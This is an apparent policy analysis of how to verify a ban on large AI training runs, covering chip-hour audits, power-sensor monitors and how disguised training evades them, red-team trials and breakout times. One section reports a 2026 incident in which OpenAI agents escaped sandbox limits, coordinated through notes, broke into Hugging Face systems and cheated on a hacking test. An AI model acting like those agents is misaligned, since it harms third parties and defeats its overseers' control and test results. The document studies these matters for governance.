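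The factor of 10,000 is uncertain. The experiments with fewer exchanges used models of 150 million to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the one in the example. A 1.1-billion-parameter model performed slightly worse than it would have with ordinary training, and the 7-billion-parameter test seems to have lacked a comparison at equal compute. The compression result came from fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the two savings may not multiply fully in a frontier run. But developers have had two more years to improve these methods, and a ban would give them a strong reason to try. Scher and Thiergart doubt that training will ever need as little communication as text does, though they expect that governments would have to revise the limits.

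Slow links would also barely affect AI development if developers came to spend most of their compute on having existing models write training data, because the pods could do that work separately and send out only text.

If better methods for training over slow links let sites in different cities train one model together, governments also cannot safely exempt a site just because it has only a few thousand chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that developers can spread a run over many sites with hardly any loss of efficiency. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Under its plan, which does not rely on slow links to prevent distributed training, states would install special verification hardware in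 data centres and build a shared data centre where both sides could check sensitive work without revealing it.

Their conclusion is a fair answer to the claim that distributed training makes verification impossible. It is less helpful to governments that want a ban next year, since slow links were among the few checks they could have introduced quickly.

### Accounting for the hours

An operator that needs fast links for permitted work has to account for its chips' time instead. It keeps a register of every job. For training jobs, the register contains everything needed to repeat them, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors pick short segments of these jobs at random and re-run them in the trusted data centre. If re-running a segment from one saved copy produces the next, the declared job took place. Ideally the inspectors would learn only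 whether the results matched.

Inspectors can detect false log entries by checking a small sample. On the figures used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 3% of the chip-hours that 100,000 chips provide in a year. If an operator covered such a run with false entries, and inspectors re-ran 100 segments chosen at random from all the chip-hours, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one false entry.

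The main weakness is the trusted data centre. The records contain the code and weights of the operator's best models, which a government may come to guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Both sides would have to believe that the building and its hardware could not leak the code or weights. Inference is also harder to check because running the same model twice on the same question can give slightly different results. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these differences so that inspectors would not mistake them for cheating.

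Even a true entry leaves some doubt about how much computing a job took. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations during training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a job that needs 10^25 FLOP on paper but takes 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. Inspectors who confirm that the job happened may still not know which figure is right, and forbidden work could account for the difference. Slow links avoid this problem because a pod that has them could not have joined a large run, whatever it was doing.

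Operators would probably combine the methods. Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 chips shows that 60% of the year's 876 million chip-hours were in pods with slow links. Inspectors confirm another 25% by re-running samples and 12% by checking power readings. That leaves 3%, or 26 million chip-hours, just under the 28 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at full rated speed. If a tenth of the hours checked by re-running samples were used for something else, the unexplained total rises to 48 million and the site fails.

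Unexplained hours also add up across sites. If ten sites each passed with 3% of their hours unexplained, the total would be 263 million hours, enough for nine such runs if the sites could train together. Governments would therefore have to set the allowance for a whole country, and a country with millions of chips would have to account for nearly all of its chips' hours.

Inspectors might check the total with an electricity meter, since every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well this works on Nvidia's A100 chips. Power readings alone are nearly useless for checking the total, because some operations take about 25 times as much energy as others, so the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip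 could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of calculation run faster than the kind the operator declared.

Energy meters become much more useful when inspectors can also re-run the declared work and measure how much energy it should take. If the operator accepts further restrictions as well, the share of the site's computing that could stay hidden falls to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, that would still allow a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in about six and a half months, or 10^24 in two days. These are upper limits, and an operator might not reach them. They suggest that energy accounting could soon be precise enough to catch a frontier run, but that enforcing the MIRI draft's much lower threshold would require other checks too.

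### Recognising training by its use of electricity

A chip's power use can also help distinguish training from inference, because its current drops briefly when it updates the weights during training, in a way that does not happen during inference. Scher and Thiergart doubted that a general rule for spotting such patterns would work against a state, which might disguise its training by slowing it by, say, 20%. They instead proposed recording a baseline at each site. Inspectors would have access to the code for a limited time, watch the operator do its usual permitted work, and record the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards they would check only that new readings matched the baseline. They would look at the code again if the readings changed or the operator wanted to run a new kind of job.

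Two teams tested general rules in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements that Nvidia chips already make of themselves, such as temperature, power and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a program that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, which would put about 3,000 chips under suspicion at a site with 100,000 chips all doing permitted work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of disguised training when the program had not seen the disguise before. The operator's own software handles the measurements, so a state could falsify them unless tamper-proof hardware protected them.

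An inspector can avoid that problem by clamping a sensor around the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models they had not used to build it. They then disguised the training in four ways. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having been given examples of them. It detected the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at the drop in current. The disguises made training 28% to 69% slower, which is more than Scher and Thiergart's illustrative 20%, but a determined state could accept the delay.

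Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found no published test of the baseline method with outside sensors before his own in November 2026. He also used a sensor on a single H200. His program learned only from recordings of permitted work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

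These results depend on a good baseline. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the baseline, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice such a fault at once. A baseline that contains some training is more dangerous, because the monitor then classifies training as normal and raises no alarm. A small amount was enough to hide one kind of training completely. Inspectors would therefore have to be certain what the operator was running while they recorded the baseline, which Scher and Thiergart feared might be difficult. Inspectors would also have to run known examples of training from time to time to check that the monitor still worked. Baselines also go out of date. When Kimpson used a baseline of only a few minutes from one day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

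The test was also small, using one chip and an AI model with 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than the one in the pod example. Nobody adapted the disguises to this monitor, and they did not include the kind that had worked best against the earlier programs. A data centre serving hundreds of models would need many more baselines. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at the same time, which would help inspectors distinguish it from random false alarms, but nobody has tested this at a real site.

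A power meter for the whole building would be simpler to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange data about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without training. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. A state that used it to get the equivalent of a 10^26 run would therefore need roughly two to four times as much compute, and the longer run would leave more time for detection.

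All the power data in that study were simulated, and the meter detects a regular rhythm that other kinds of work can also produce. The result is still encouraging because inspectors could use such a meter without touching the chips or seeing any code. The two years that Scher and Thiergart allowed for the baseline method have now passed, and the method has got as far as a good laboratory test.

### Secure processors and inference-only chips

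Inspectors would need fewer outside sensors if they could trust the hardware. In one design, a small secure processor sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the box. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare the contents of the chip's memory with the operator's register, or encrypt the chip's messages so that only approved chips could read them, which would enforce pods without special cables. Governments could change the processor's rules later, and they would not need to know where the chip was if the box were secure enough.

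Both sides would have to trust the processor and the box completely. If one government makes them, the other will suspect a backdoor, and Scher and Thiergart know of few precedents for a fast processor trusted equally by rivals. Governments would also have to decide what the processor should look for, since secure hardware would not fix a bad test for training. Progress seems slow. The study of A100 chips by Kimpson and colleagues, revised in November 2026, still says the tamper-resistant parts needed to protect a chip's own measurements do not exist yet.

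Chips that can run models but not train them would remove most of these problems. An inspector would only need to confirm the type of chip and count them. Companies such as Groq already sell chips that specialise in inference, but they did not design them to make training impossible. MIRI thinks these chips would probably be inefficient for the first stage of training, but that a determined state might use them for it anyway. One programmer has already described training a model on Amazon's inference chip.

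The larger weakness of inference-only chips is that companies already own millions of chips, most of which can train models. Until governments removed or monitored those, new inference-only chips would add capacity for permitted work without reducing the capacity for forbidden training. Inference-only chips also could not handle the small training runs and fine-tuning that most proposals allow, so some ordinary chips would have to stay in use under other checks.

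### How the checks could support each other

To hide a forbidden training run, a state would have to defeat every check that applied to it. If three checks each had a 70% chance of catching the run, and evading one did not make it easier to evade the others, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 97%. Baker and colleagues favour combining checks in this way. They propose security features in the chips, taps on the network cables, outside sensors, whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The last three need little new technology, and a frontier training run involves enough people that one of them might talk.

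This arithmetic overstates the inspectors' chance of catching a violation, though, because failures of the different checks would probably be related. A government that can install false records in a data centre can also choose loyal staff to work there, and a new training method could weaken the link limits at every site on the same day. The combination is still much better than any single check, but nobody can use separate laboratory tests to calculate how good it is.

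### A test against a determined opponent

Governments could test whether forbidden training can be told apart from permitted work by trying to disguise it. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses. A useful trial would need several real data centres, a red team with the skills and secrecy of an intelligence agency, and inspectors who do not know when that team is at work.

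Suppose three sites have 4,000 H100s between them and serve ordinary customers under the full set of checks. Each week a coin toss decides whether an attacking team tries to complete a training run of 10^23 FLOP. A tenth of the chips could do this in about a week if disguise and slow links did not slow the run, so the attackers would have to hide more chips than that or find a disguise that slows it very little. They know exactly how the checks work and can change their methods after each attempt. At the end of the week the inspectors say whether a run took place, and an independent referee tests any model the attackers produced.

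After 60 weeks, about 30 would have included an attack and 30 would not. If the inspectors caught all 30 attacks, they could be 95% confident of catching at least nine in ten attacks of the same kind. Avoiding false accusations matters just as much, because inspectors who made them in five of the 30 weeks without an attack would soon wreck an agreement between two governments that distrust each other.

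At $2.50 per chip-hour, the trial would use about $100 million of computing, much of which could keep serving customers. A full shutdown would lose that much rental value in about 75 minutes. The trial's result would hold only for declared chips and for training methods the attackers knew, so governments would have to repeat the trial whenever someone found a way to train with less communication.

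## Whether the danger lies in the work that is still permitted

Even if inspectors caught every attack in such a trial, people might be no safer, because the rule might forbid the wrong thing. A ban on large training runs treats the size of a run as a proxy for the danger of the resulting model. Scher and Thiergart call this "an imprecise approach to AI risk reduction" and expect the proxy to get worse. The ban can also be too strict, because it would stop a very large run even if the developer could show convincingly that the model was safe.

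AI could still become more dangerous under a ban on large training runs. Developers could train existing models further, let them use more compute on each task, put them to work on AI research, or find methods that get more out of each FLOP.

### Further training of existing models

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 1.5 model by increasing reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and says that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis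 ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

If Kimi K2.5 took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to make, about as much as gpt-oss-120B, Cursor's additional training took about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would permit that training, and so would any ban that counted only the compute used to make new models. The MIRI draft would forbid it, because it used about 280 times the draft's limit for post-training.

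OpenAI's models improved in a similar way. SemiAnalysis says that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came entirely from post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. If the earlier trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. These are outsiders' estimates, but if they are roughly right, a ban on larger pretraining runs would have done little to slow OpenAI during that period.

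There is also good evidence that large runs still matter. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best post-trained performance that developers have reached with a given amount of pretraining compute. This performance rises consistently with pretraining compute, even though larger models sometimes score worse than smaller ones before post-training. A cap on pretraining compute should therefore limit what post-training can achieve.

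Post-training may also have little room left to grow before it needs very large amounts of compute. Epoch AI reports that in early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said they could not keep increasing reinforcement learning at the same rate for more than one or two years, because they would reach the limits of their computing infrastructure. Once post-training needs that much compute, a FLOP limit that covers it will restrict it. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which suggests it doesn't expect more training of Kimi K2.5 to work as well.

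### More computing for each task

A model can also do better without further training if it uses more computing on each question. *Thomson* (2026) compares this approach with post-training on an open model, Qwen3.5-397B. With about four times the usual computing per question, the original model's average score rose by 6.1 points to 71.2. A post-trained version scored 71.9 with the usual amount. The extra computing therefore gained nearly as much as post-training, but the operator has to pay for it on every question.

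Returns on extra inference compute diminish quickly. Accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). If each fourfold increase added six points, a 12-point gain would take 16 times the compute and an 18-point gain would take 64 times. A developer that switched its training chips to serving customers might double the compute for each task, which would add about three points.

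Averages are a poor guide to danger, though, because someone with one harmful purpose can spend far more on it than a company spends on a typical customer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple hypothesis in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. If so, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using a hundred times as much compute per task. A state could easily afford this for a few hundred tasks. The actual tradeoff varies with the task and the size of the model, and for some tasks extra inference may never be enough.

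Epoch AI argues that new, harder tasks often need a lot of inference because they take many steps, but that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. Under a ban on training, cheaper chips and better software would continue to lower that cost.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning runs in May and June. Agents in those runs found ways around the limits on contacting each other and reaching the internet. During one run, agents attempted elaborate cheating more often over time, and the training rewarded these attempts.

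In July the company tested one of the resulting models, a research prototype, without the safeguards it uses for customers. Agents that were stuck on their tasks left notes for each other, got onto the internet through flaws in internal software, and searched other companies' systems for the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

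The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers were already using, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller part in the incident. So the danger didn't come from a model of unprecedented size. OpenAI attributes it mainly to agents that used extremely large amounts of reasoning effort. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also mentions the "substantial amount of inference compute" they used in getting out.

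A full shutdown would have prevented the break-in if it had been in force by early July, but it would have achieved little as an emergency response. OpenAI noticed the activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face a day later, after Hugging Face had stopped the intruders on its own systems.

The effect of a training ban would have depended on when it began. A ban that began on July 1 would have changed nothing, because the break-in happened while finished models were running. One that began in April would probably have stopped the reinforcement learning that taught the prototype to cheat, but only if it covered post-training. If the MIRI draft's limits had been in force since mid-2025, they would probably have prevented both models from existing in that form. OpenAI has not said how many FLOP it used to train either model.

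A system-level stop would have been by far the least disruptive way to prevent the incident, since the prototype had no customers. OpenAI also had chances to use one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the notes and the internet in late May, and that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. The people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what these early signs meant.

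OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although it is easier to recognise a kind of misbehaviour after studying an example of it. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. It also found that the model was over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but anyone who runs an open model can leave such protections out.

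The incident is strong evidence against relying on a training limit alone, but weak evidence for a full shutdown, because much narrower measures would have worked. OpenAI's own response was to lock away the prototype's weights, pause reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold, while keeping its products in service.

### Existing models as researchers

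If AI models can do AI research, running them can make AI more capable. The best public sign of the size of this effect is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with AI's help. The estimate does not show how much of that improvement would have continued under a ban on large training runs.

Gan assumes a much larger effect later on. In his model, research with the same compute goes ten times as fast with AI that outperforms the top human experts as with AI that only automates machine learning engineering. As a result, the first half of the progress between those two levels takes about 15 months, and the second half takes three. Nobody has measured the tenfold figure, and the companies in his model can train new AI systems whenever they like.

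Researchers could keep most of their computing under a ban on final training runs alone. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* extends the earlier finding about OpenAI to the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Existing models could design and run the experiments still permitted around the clock. The MIRI team would add controls on inference once a model can do a large part of AI research, but given the progress of 2026, an agreement would probably need those controls from the start.

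Such research is likely to produce better methods. The MIRI draft uses an average rate of progress, a threefold yearly fall in the FLOP needed for a given ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expresses more concern about sudden discoveries, especially ones that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because governments might get little warning. It also considers approaches to AI other than deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Such an approach might need so little compute that no FLOP limit would stop it.

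### How long a breakout would take

Permitted work leaves usable chips in place, and a government that abandons the agreement can use them at once. For 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the breakout time for a run of 10^26 FLOP is about 29 days. Other governments have to notice the violation, agree on a response and carry it out within that time.

Switching the chips off barely changes this:

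| Starting position | Time to a model at the 10^26 level |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips in use for inference | 29 days |
| The same chips, switched off but still installed | 29 days, plus hours or days to restart |
| One million chips in use | 3 days |
| 100,000 chips in use, after two years of threefold yearly progress in methods | 3 days |
| Chips and chip factories decommissioned | Perhaps a decade or more |

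One million chips is a realistic number for a single company. Cursor is training its new model at Colossus 2, an installation that it says has the equivalent of one million H100s.

The first line may somewhat overstate how fast a cheat could train a model. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers use 15% to 35% of a chip's rated speed in pretraining, which would stretch the 29 days to between 33 and 77. But a government that already had a strong model would need less new training. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% of rated speed for reinforcement learning, and at those speeds the 100,000 chips would complete 10^25 FLOP of post-training in six to 23 days. If the government only wanted to use existing models for forbidden research, it could start immediately.

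A full shutdown does have one advantage here, because rivals would detect a violation sooner. They might notice within a day that a large site had started drawing power again, but might need a week to be sure that a site serving customers was secretly training a model. On the figures above, they would have about 28 days left to respond in the first case and 22 in the second.

Governments could lengthen the breakout itself only by removing or destroying chips, and destroying them works only if the chip factories also close. In the year to mid-2026, chip companies sold the equivalent of about 52,000 H100s a day worldwide. A government with access to that supply could replace 100,000 destroyed chips with two days of production, though installing them would take longer.

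Chip numbers also matter if the two countries come closer to having equal compute. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the halted leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the stock of chips grow while pausing software improvements, and would destroy the chips if the deal failed. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises this plan. It takes the project's estimate that ten times as much compute speeds up AI-driven progress about fivefold, and calculates that a burst of progress that would otherwise last a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

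Forethought doubts that the threat to destroy the chips would prevent this. Even a few days' delay in detecting the violation could be too long, and the victim would have to act before the cheat could defend its sites or copy its models elsewhere. The victim might also not want to act. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would lose its own in return, and the United States might still have the better models. Forethought would rather stop making chips and let software improve slowly, partly because governments could switch to adding chips later but would find it very hard to scrap chips that had become valuable. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

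### Replies that narrow what is permitted

Supporters of selective permission can answer each of these dangers with another restriction, but every restriction forbids some useful work as well.

Governments could lower the thresholds as methods improve. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain, the MIRI draft's post-training limit would fall from 10^23 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^22 after two years. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model with 32 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens of medical records. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The hospitals could train the model in the first year with approval, but after two years they would need an exemption.

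Limits on research would slow improvement in methods, so the thresholds could fall more slowly. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracking key researchers, monitoring their work and writing a ban on AI research into the rules that AI models follow. They think the last of these faces no technical hurdle. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They expect that after a few years of work, developers could make current models refuse to help break an agreement, but that this may be extremely difficult with future models. A coding assistant that refused to do AI research would also refuse some ordinary programming requests, because much of the work looks the same.

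Monitoring inference would address both harmful use and research by existing models. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They suggest keeping the weights inside secure data centres and watching those centres closely. This would end new open releases of powerful models, and it would not recover the copies people already have. OpenAI already monitors all work in which its most capable models, the Astra class, can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If a service handled ten million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise a thousand false alarms a day. Customers would also have to accept that someone might read their work.

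A cap on computing per task would be simpler to enforce, but it would stop long searches for new drugs as well as long searches for security flaws.

Capability tests would let governments judge models by what they can do instead of by FLOP. Barnett and colleagues propose requiring a halt or stronger security once a model reaches a threshold such as being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Outside organisations can already run such tests, but Scher and Thiergart regard the science as immature. An inspector also has to confirm that the model under test is the one the company runs. The Hugging Face incident adds two complications. A test that gives a model little computing may miss what it can do with a lot, and a test that gives it a lot may itself be dangerous.

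Models that failed the tests would have to be withdrawn, and they would probably include the ones customers value most. Suppose a rule that allows all inference preserves $1.1 billion of value a day, half of which comes from models that fail the tests. If customers recovered 60% of that half by switching to weaker models, the tests would cost $220 million a day, or about $80 billion a year. That is much less than a full shutdown would cost, but the loss would fall on services that a training ban was supposed to spare.

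### Evidence that a training limit is enough

Governments could find out fairly cheaply how much existing models can improve without large training runs. They could give twenty competing teams the same strong open model, let each use up to 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and after a year compare the results with the best models that companies had trained without a limit. At $2.50 per chip-hour and Epoch AI's assumed speeds for reinforcement learning, each team's full allowance would cost between $350,000 and $1.4 million. The limit would be mostly effective if the best team closed only a tenth of the gap between the original model and the companies' models, but far too weak if it closed most of that gap.

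Testers could also run existing models on dangerous tasks in a securely isolated laboratory, giving them increasing amounts of computing power. If performance levels off well below the point of serious harm, even at budgets only a state could afford, a training limit looks much safer. If performance keeps rising, governments need controls on inference whatever they decide about training.

Measuring the effect of AI on research would require a separate experiment. One group of researchers would use the best existing models and another would work without them, both with only enough computing for runs below the limit. After a year, evaluators would measure how much each group had reduced the FLOP needed to reach a fixed score. A threefold or smaller reduction in the group with AI would suggest that governments could keep up by adjusting the thresholds from time to time. A thirtyfold reduction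 would mean that, after a year, a training run within a limit of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the experiment began.
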